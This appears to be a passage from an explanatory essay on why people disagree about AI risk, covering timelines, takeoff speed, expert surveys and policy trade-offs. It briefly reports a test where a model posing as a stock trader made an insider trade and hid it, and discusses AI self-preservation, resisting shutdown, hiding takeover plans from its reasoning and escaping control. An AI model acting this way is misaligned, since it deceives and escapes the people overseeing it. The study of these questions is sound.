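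One pair from the debate about jobs shows how a difference in period can look like a contradiction. The economist Paul Krugman said he didn't see robots taking all our jobs, and concluded that a universal basic income wasn't currently warranted. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said AI would displace few workers in the next five years and many more over the next 15 to 20. Krugman was talking about the present, and Lee's near-term forecast was mild. The models still classified the pair as a clash because they interpreted Krugman's remark as a denial that robots would ever take all the jobs. He may have meant that, but his conclusion about current policy didn't depend on it.

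The guests also spoke up to eight years apart. If one said in 2018 that something was ten years away and another said the same in 2026, they meant 2028 and 2036. Someone who compared their answers without checking the recording dates would think they agreed.

The disagreement in the researchers' main example on existential risk may also be partly about time. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks are manageable if people develop AI gradually and add safeguards as they go. Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which he compared to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. If the yearly risk of losing control were small but constant, as in the two engineers example, LeCun could be right about the next decade and Yampolskiy about the next thousand years. Agreeing on a period would not settle everything, because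 LeCun expects good AI systems to stop the rogue ones, while Yampolskiy thinks humanity might not survive the first failure.

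## Is the dispute now about how fast the world changes after human-level AI?

Among people who already expect human-level AI soon, the dispute is now largely about how fast the world would change afterward. A decade ago, people who worried about AI risk and people who didn't disagreed mainly about when such AI would arrive. Many of those who aren't worried now expect it within ten years, but they disagree with the worried about how quickly it would change the physical world. They also disagree about whether people could keep control of such AI, and agreeing on dates wouldn't settle that.

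Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026) that the dispute is "secretly still mostly about timelines", because many people who aren't worried expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time after that to transform the world. She recalls that people used to argue over whether AGI was more than a century away or might be only 20 years away. Now even relative sceptics expect it in ten years, five years or "negative two months", meaning they think it already exists.

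### Years of progress per calendar year

Researchers call how fast this change happens takeoff speed. In 2014 Bostrom defined it as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but Cotra finds both terms slippery and looks at physical technology instead. She compares future progress with the average pace at which people have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technology over the past 20 years. If AI became able to do all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028, she would measure takeoff speed by how many years of progress, at the old pace, they then made in each calendar year.

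One of the three answers Cotra describes is a fast takeoff, in which AI takes over AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, and within months AI is far more capable than any human. Physical technology barely changes during those months. Then, in months, weeks or even days, the new AI invents technology that would have taken people centuries.

In a slow takeoff, the same feedback loop needs machines that can also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on. Physical technology therefore starts to speed up earlier and more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will make research modestly faster or merely prevent a slowdown.

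An example shows how far apart these views are. If AI automates science in mid-2028, the technology people would otherwise have had in 2100 is about 72 years of progress away. The rates below are illustrative, and in a real takeoff the rate would keep rising.

| View | Years of progress per calendar year | When the technology of 2100 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 1 | 2100 |
| No takeoff, research modestly faster | 1.5 | 2076 |
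| Slow takeoff | 10 | 2035 |
| Fast takeoff | 100 | 2029 |

Cotra thinks this number underlies many other disputes. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on all the others. If progress continues at the old pace, that country's weapons would be only six months ahead. The number also affects whether slowing AI down seems worthwhile. Cotra thinks it is if people get a year or two with the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200.

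### Expecting AGI by 2030 and more jobs by the mid-2030s

Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, about a conference panel of roughly ten people, many of them investors and technologists. The moderator asked whether AI that could do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030, and at least seven raised their hands. He later asked whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, and eight said it would, so at least five people must have given both answers.

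Those answers are consistent if employers take many years to adopt AGI. But when Cotra pressed some of the panellists, they backed away from the moderator's definition and said that in a sense we already have AGI. Part of the disagreement may be about what "AGI" means. Someone who calls today's chatbots AGI can say that little has changed since AGI arrived, and will seem to expect a very slow takeoff. Cotra acknowledges this in a footnote to her Planned Obsolescence post, saying that people with the shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a milder kind of AGI.

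Even people who have thought carefully about AGI disagree widely about how much it would speed up economic growth. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, said that some expect it to add 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. Cotra sees "a very strong correlation" between how worried people are about AI and how much they expect it to speed up science and industry.

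That is her impression from conversations, but the 2023 debate between skeptics and concerned participants gives it some support, since the concerned group also thought very fast economic growth was much more likely. Yet some participants thought such growth would lower the risk, so a person can expect fast change and still be worried about AI for other reasons.

Different expectations about speed can also lead people with similar goals to support opposite policies. According to Cotra, people who want to accelerate AI often think society will take 50 or 100 years to absorb it, and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear extinction think the change could take anywhere from a week to five years, and would like to stretch it to perhaps ten. Wiblin pointed out that both camps might want about the same pace. If so, better forecasts could bring them together, which forecasts couldn't do if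 the camps wanted different futures.

### An explosion within two years, or within thirty

The AI Impacts survey asked researchers what would happen after HLMI, its term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues report these medians from 2023, each based on about 300 answers:

| Outcome | 2 years after HLMI | 30 years after HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress in technology worldwide | 20% | 80% |
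| AI vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

If asked whether there will be an explosion of progress after human-level AI, the median researcher would say "probably not" within two years and "probably" within 30 years. These answers imply a chance of about 11% a year for the first two years. If the yearly chance is constant after that, it is about 5%. The cumulative probability would then be 31% five years after human-level AI and 46% after ten, and would pass 50% in the twelfth year.

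Respondents also judged the argument for an intelligence explosion itself, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years. The median researcher thought there was "about an even chance" that this was broadly correct. That doesn't conflict with the 31%, because the five-year limit applies only to the acceleration, which could start long after HLMI.

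By Cotra's definition, the median researcher expects a takeoff that may take decades. That is slower than her slow case, in which the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Researchers also thought explosive technological progress was more likely than AI vastly better than humans, both two years and 30 years after human-level AI. Many of them seem to believe that AI could transform technology without becoming superintelligent. If it did, Bostrom's and Cotra's definitions of takeoff would give different speeds.

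The survey's results over time fit her account of how the debate has changed. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but nearly all their estimates of what would follow it stayed the same. The exception was the estimated chance that AI would be vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI, which rose from 50% to 60%.

The medians don't show whether the researchers who expected a fast takeoff were also the ones most afraid of extinction, so they can't confirm the rest of her argument. AI Impacts could check this for any respondents who answered both questions.

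### How large an effect by 2040?

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. These are the average probabilities, with the first row calculated as the remainder:

| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
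| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Cotra had written that both people who are worried about AI and people who aren't now feel that AI of at least level 8 is close. The panel largely agrees. Experts gave a 70% chance of level 8 or above by 2040, and superforecasters gave about 66%. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

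The panel's forecasts don't fit Cotra's description of sceptics who expect AGI first and transformation much later. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because a few very high answers can pull an average above the median. Still, some experts apparently expect AI to matter more than electricity before it meets the panel's strict definition of AGI.

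Silver's scale measures the size of the effect, so two people who both answer "level 8 by 2040" could still disagree about takeoff speed. One might expect a steady rise over 14 years and the other a sudden jump in 2039.

### AI 2027 against AI as normal technology

Two works from April 2025 have come to represent the two sides. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)".

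Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and use then spreads through the economy as organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better AI doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs.

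They also warn against confusing access with use. OpenAI could make its "thinking" models available to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but nearly a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. That November, Asterisk published their points of agreement as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both teams thought that "strong AGI" probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025. By strong AGI they meant AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. The teams would therefore have little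 to debate about 2028 but a great deal to debate about 2040.

The teams' writings suggest four main differences:

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor | What the difference is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI exist? | Medians of 2030 to 2035, as of November 2025 | Not soon. People will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Dates |
| How fast will AI spread through the economy? | Gradually until strong AGI, then very fast | Gradually, over decades | How technology spreads |
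| What happens if AI improves itself? | Its abilities jump far beyond human level | Limits outside the AI still hold it back | Causes |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Yes, and it doesn't seem especially hard | Causes |

The disagreement about dates partly follows from the disagreement about how technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn much of what it needs from real work in organisations. If organisations adopt AI slowly, AI also learns slowly, and strong AGI comes later.

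Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the other side that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal. But this condition covers deployment as well as development, so the dispute is not only about when strong AGI will arrive. Deploying it within ten years would require getting past most of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades to overcome.

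In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan found another way the sides talk past each other. Narayanan said that slow takeoff was "core to my thinking", and Cotra replied that they were asking nearly opposite questions. She said AI may take a very long time to replace the last human worker, because the most cautious and heavily regulated professions will adopt it last. But she was worried about the first explosive consequence, which might come from criminals or others not slowed by regulators.

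Suppose 100 industries adopt advanced AI at different times, the first after two years and the last after 60. Cotra could be right that serious danger starts in two years even if Narayanan is right that the transformation takes 60. In the debate, Narayanan accepted that the world would face massive risks, such as engineered pandemics, before machines did all the work, but he questioned how much AI would add to those risks.

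### How far have the dates moved?

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027*, have revised their dates for strong AGI several times, but by much less than the gap between the two sides. When they published it, their median dates were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. By November 2025, according to Asterisk, these had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

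In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again. They now often forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

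The AI Futures Project's next update, published in mid-2026, shows how Kokotajlo gets such a date. He estimated that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast, which is a gain of 1 if their speed without AI is 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. The estimate of current speed relies partly on self-reports by AI companies' employees, who may exaggerate.

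The team also checked the scenario against events and found that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* described. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The November forecast mentioned earlier was for a more capable system in 2027, one that can replace human AI researchers.

In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project explained that these dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast what will happen in a world with regulators and cautious institutions. The two sets of dates aren't directly comparable, because only Narayanan and Kapoor's are predictions of when something will happen rather than how soon it could.

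### Which side does the evidence from 2026 support?

The evidence on what AI can do favours *AI 2027*. Williams (2026), a philosopher with sceptical leanings, collects much of it in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Williams reports that the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. That is roughly an elevenfold increase each year rather than a threefold one. Williams also cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

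In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. The METR estimate counts against that claim. AI that helps people improve AI still needs those people, but it is closer to self-improvement than "nowhere close" suggests.

The evidence is much less informative about whether AI will change the rest of the world quickly. Mathematical proofs don't need factories, customers or regulators, so mathematics could advance quickly on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that no breakthrough in AI's abilities should make people doubt their thesis, because they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

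Kokotajlo's forecasting record gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In 2021 he described how AI might develop up to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say he was mostly wrong about the effects on society, and he conceded this. The AI Futures Project found a similar pattern in *AI 2027*. Its section on coding in early 2026 was nearly right, but China's government apparently hadn't merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described. The largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. These errors show that society can react more slowly than forecasters expect, but they don't show how it would react to AI far more capable than today's.

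A lack of visible change in the physical world would not refute a fast takeoff either. In Cotra's fast case, physical technology hardly improves until after AI has become superhuman, so both the fast view and the no-takeoff view initially predict little physical change. Better early evidence would come from inside AI companies. In a 2025 discussion, Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if companies began trusting AI to lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. He said it would "substantially change my views". He also said that a general-purpose assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights in 2025 or 2026 would be a big shift.

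### Is takeoff speed really about time?

A critic could object that Cotra stretches the word "timelines", because the two sides disagree about what drives or limits change, and their different timelines follow from that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because they think institutions and habits limit what AI can do. *AI 2027* predicts that self-improving AI will overcome those limits, making change fast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that the core of their thesis is an account of causes.

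Every forecast of a date, including the date of AGI, depends on assumptions about causes. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Takeoff then lasts four years if effective compute grows tenfold each year, and more than eight if it grows threefold. People who disagree about this cause, the growth rate, will therefore disagree about when AI could automate all cognitive tasks.

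A fairer test is whether the two sides' probabilities converge at distant dates, as they do when people disagree only about timing. Cotra's fast and slow cases pass easily, because both lead to an unrecognisable world within years. Narayanan and Kapoor may pass too, since they expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, but it's hard to be sure because they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 and think nobody can usefully foresee a world that different. Someone who thinks AI will never do more than keep growth at 2% a year fails the test.

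"Timelines" describes the disagreement about catastrophe less well. In the example with the technology of 2100, that technology arrives eventually on every view, in 2029 or in 2100. If the technology itself were the danger, people in the slow world would face the same risk later, and the dispute would be about timing. But if the danger is that people have no time to build defences, people in the slow world might never face it. Cotra's examples of the six-month lead and the extra year or two to adapt are mostly about dangers that come from speed. If speed is the danger, people who disagree about takeoff speed also disagree about whether a catastrophe will ever happen.

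Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI as Normal Technology* that their economic argument and their safety argument are largely independent, and that a reader can accept one without the other. If new evidence persuaded them that AI will transform the economy within five years, they could still believe that people can keep control of AI without solving alignment, a view that would contradict *AI 2027*.

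## What do people still dispute once the dates are agreed?

People who agree on when powerful AI will arrive still disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, largely because they disagree about whether humans could control it. Even those who agree about the danger can disagree about how much people should do about it now.

### Assuming that the machines exist

In one question of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, mentioned earlier, researchers had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, but Grace and colleagues report that individual answers varied widely:

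| Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| At least 5% | 58% |
| At least 10% | 38% |
| At least 25% | 10% |

Forty-two percent of researchers gave a probability below 5%, while one in ten gave at least 25%. Doubts about whether high-level machine intelligence will ever exist can't explain that difference, because everyone had to assume that it would.

Many researchers were also unsure themselves, with about 64% giving some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Two people who call themselves an optimist and a pessimist may therefore give extremely bad outcomes the same probability.

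Timing can still affect people's answers because the question doesn't say when HLMI arrives, and a later arrival leaves more time to prepare. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. If two people accepted both guesses, but one imagined superintelligence arriving in 2030 and the other in 2060, the first would put the risk at 42% and the second at 12%.

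The survey allows a rough check on whether researchers think this way. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer, which on McAleese's guess should have raised the estimated danger by about 13 percentage points. Instead, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. That fall may not mean much, since the answers to two other questions about extinction barely changed. But none of the three rose by close to 13 points, so most researchers probably don't tie the danger closely to the date.

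### Similar dates, very different risks

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety answered a survey about AGI timelines and risks. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers adopt it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Half of the respondents gave dates between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave a date later than 2045.

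Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%. Everyone's AGI date was at least 55 years before 2100, so the people who gave low estimates probably weren't expecting the same danger to arrive soon after 2100.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.25. Squaring that shows that differences in dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The standard deviation of those estimates was 24 percentage points. If the relationship is a straight line, it would still be about 23 points among people who gave the same AGI date.

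With only 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly be as strong as −0.48, but even then expected dates would account for less than a quarter of the variation. The result also applies only to people who expect AGI fairly soon. In a group whose expected dates ranged from 2030 to 2150, dates would matter more, especially for a question with a deadline of 2100.

Some of the remaining spread comes from the wording. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The question also covered every cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 59 respondents don't represent experts in general, since few people attend such a summit unless they already take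 these risks seriously.

Dates did affect what the respondents wanted to do. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned towards spending less.

### A tool or an agent?

Field used the 2025 survey mentioned earlier to study what separates worried experts from unworried ones. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics and 16% worked in industry.

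Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from the commonest objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers. These are the average ratings for four of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
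| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers and academics disagreed at least as much about whether people can always turn AI off (1.6 points apart) as about whether AGI is too far away (1.3 points apart). Someone who believes people can always turn AI off has little reason to worry, whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2090.

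Field found that the experts' answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to try to preserve itself and gain control.

The experts who saw AI as a tool also knew less about AI safety. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will have reason to protect itself and gather resources. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was only −0.23. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than its supervisors. Of the people who knew this term at least fairly well, 15% thought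 we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about the research, as may also be true of the AI Impacts respondents who had thought more about AI risk. The sample makes it hard to tell which explanation is right, because it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, and they both knew the terms and worried more.

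An experiment within the survey gives the first explanation little support. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article about AI, then asked them for their ratings again. Opinions hardly changed after any of the passages. But only 87 participants reached this stage, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of the effect that years of reading might have.

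### Powerful AI soon, with little danger

Some researchers who know the safety literature well have become less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he argues that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". He gives no date for AGI, and his argument doesn't depend on one because it is about how AI responds to training.

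According to the classic argument for AI danger, an AI trained to score well on an imperfect measure of what its developers want will come to value things that people don't. Garriga-Alonso replies that companies have done more and more of this training, yet "the AIs are really nice and somewhat naive" and have mostly become better at doing what their developers intend.

He discusses a well-known test in which a model playing a stock trader made an illegal insider trade and covered it up. He thinks the model guessed that its managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. He cites a result that this behaviour almost disappeared when instructions strongly discouraged it and occurred nearly every time when they strongly encouraged it. He also expects each well-behaved model to help train the next one.

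The objection he takes most seriously is that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to keep such a plan out of their written reasoning, and researchers have never seen one there. This answer weakens if later models can plan without writing their reasoning down. He still lists bioterrorism and the danger that one person takes power forever among the remaining problems.

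Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He thinks current models are better aligned than he had expected, and is optimistic about using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI.

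Other researchers are less reassured by the same models. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said, "We're still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because the models weren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said that when models become far more capable than people, "lots of stuff starts breaking down".

They disagree about how much today's evidence shows. Suppose someone who starts out thinking disaster is 45% likely sees that current models behave well. To end at 6.5%, the middle of Dalrymple's new range, they must think this behaviour is about 12 times as likely if AI will turn out safe as if it will turn out dangerous. If they think it is only twice as likely, they end at 29%. If they expect even dangerous AI to behave well until it outgrows its supervisors, good behaviour now is no evidence of safety, and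 they stay at 45%.

Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because progress is smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. This argument depends on takeoff speed, so the dispute is again partly about timing, but about how fast AI improves rather than when it arrives.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) takes a middle view that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. If developers halve the chance that a model seriously misbehaves while the damage it could do grows fourfold, the expected damage doubles. Two people can therefore agree that alignment is improving but disagree about whether the world is getting safer.

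People who think the problem is solvable also disagree about whether anyone will solve it. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. People who agree about the technology will still give different odds if they disagree about whether governments will make that effort.

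### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng was more concerned about the jobs AI would take.

Ng's comparison contains two arguments, that the danger is far away and that nothing useful can be done about it yet. The second appears in an earlier version of the remark, in which he said that nobody has set foot on Mars, "so how can we productively worry about this problem now?" A person could accept any forecast of when AI will become dangerous and still agree with Ng's second argument.

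Russell gave the fullest reply to the first argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). His reply, like the World Economic Forum article from 2014, relies on the time needed to prepare. He argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how much time they would need.

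The latest safe time to start is the date of the danger minus the time needed to prepare:

| Person | Expects dangerous AI in | Thinks preparation takes | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 2060 | 10 years | 2050 |
| George | 2060 | 50 years | 2010 |
| Hana | 2035 | 5 years | 2030 |

Farah and George have the same forecast, but she thinks there are decades to spare and he thinks the world started too late. Hana expects dangerous AI 25 years before George does but is less alarmed than he is. George's 50 years match McAleese's rough guess of how long it would take, counting from 2022, to solve the alignment problem.

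Russell also rejected the comparison with Mars. Nobody is about to send billions of people there, whereas companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat.

Ng's doubt about whether early work is useful is harder to answer. McAleese accepts part of it, noting that safety research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. The field's history also gives Ng some support. In 2019, when many systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever learn human values. Developers then began training models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models learned much about human values from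 it. Some of the earlier work therefore addressed a problem that later changed. But research fields take years to build, and if nobody had started until the right kind of system appeared, few people would have been ready to study it.

Many researchers combine Russell's concern with something like Ng's patience. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for rather than what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. Grace and colleagues didn't ask why, so some may have thought it too early, and others may have doubted that more work would help.

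People who expect superintelligence soon can also disagree about whether governments should act before any harm appears. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. But he told Wiblin that "government, especially in a democratic society, is sort of meant to be reactive". When he debated Max Tegmark on Doom Debates, Ball opposed banning superintelligence, while Tegmark wanted a ban until there is strong public support and a consensus that developers can build it safely. Waiting to react works if the first harms are small and governments can respond faster than the danger grows. It fails in the case of Russell's asteroid, because the first harm would leave no chance to respond.

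Delaying AI to gain time also carries risk. McAleese distinguishes risks that build up every year, such as nuclear war, from the one-off risk of creating superintelligence. A well-behaved superintelligence might end the risks that build up, so delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. McAleese guesses that a year's delay lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point. Delay would then make humanity safer overall if the other risks add 0.1 points a year, but less safe if they add two. Two people with identical views about AI could therefore disagree about a pause because one is more afraid of engineered pandemics.

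### One forecast at two discount rates

People who agree on a forecast can still set different priorities if they discount the future at different rates. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first fixes faulty medical software and prevents 10,000 deaths this year. The second lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%. The catastrophe would kill a billion people, so this prevents 100,000 deaths on average. Two ministers accept all these numbers and agree on when the catastrophe would come, but one discounts future deaths by 3% a year and the other by 7%, so they may favour different programmes.

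To compare the programmes, each minister divides the 100,000 future deaths by 1 plus the discount rate, once for every year of waiting. The results are the number of deaths this year that each would count as equally bad:

| Yearly discount rate | Catastrophe in 40 years | Catastrophe in 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3% | 30,700 | 81,300 |
| 7% | 6,700 | 62,300 |

If the catastrophe is 40 years away, the minister who discounts at 3% funds the programme against it, because its discounted benefit is 30,700, compared with 10,000 for fixing the medical software. The minister who discounts at 7% fixes the software instead. The choice switches at a discount rate of about 5.9%.

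If the catastrophe is seven years away, both ministers choose to prevent it. A minister would have to discount by about 39% a year to prefer the medical software. Seven years is roughly the time from 2026 to the safety leaders' median date for AGI, so discounting alone can't explain why someone who accepts that date would put present harms first. That person probably thinks the odds of catastrophe are much lower, doubts the programme would work, or has a different view of what is fair.

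A related moral disagreement persists even when the expected dates are near. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. Some people count those lost generations as part of the harm, while others think we owe more to people already alive. The first group will want to spend far more on preventing extinction, even if both groups expect it in 2033.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" stand for

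People often describe a bitter quarrel about AI as a dispute between those who care about the near term and those who care about the long term. It intensified in 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of the angry replies. The legal scholar Ryan Calo said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, degrading information and using up natural resources. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from real issues.

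The labels suggest that the two sides have different dates in mind, but Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used them for four different things:

| | "Near-term" can mean | "Long-term" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI that exists now | Much more advanced AI |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative ones |
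| Extremity | Harms of any size | The most severe harms |

Only the capabilities and the impacts have to do with time, and their timing can differ. A biased algorithm already in use might entrench inequality for generations. Evan Hubinger warned that AI could kill everyone within ten years, but people would call that risk "long-term" because it involves advanced AI and a speculative, extreme harm.

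Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to the labels for similar reasons. They point out that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while AI that escapes control could do serious harm within a decade. They think the two camps disagree most about how likely such an escape is. They also see a difference in values. One camp tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the other puts first the people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

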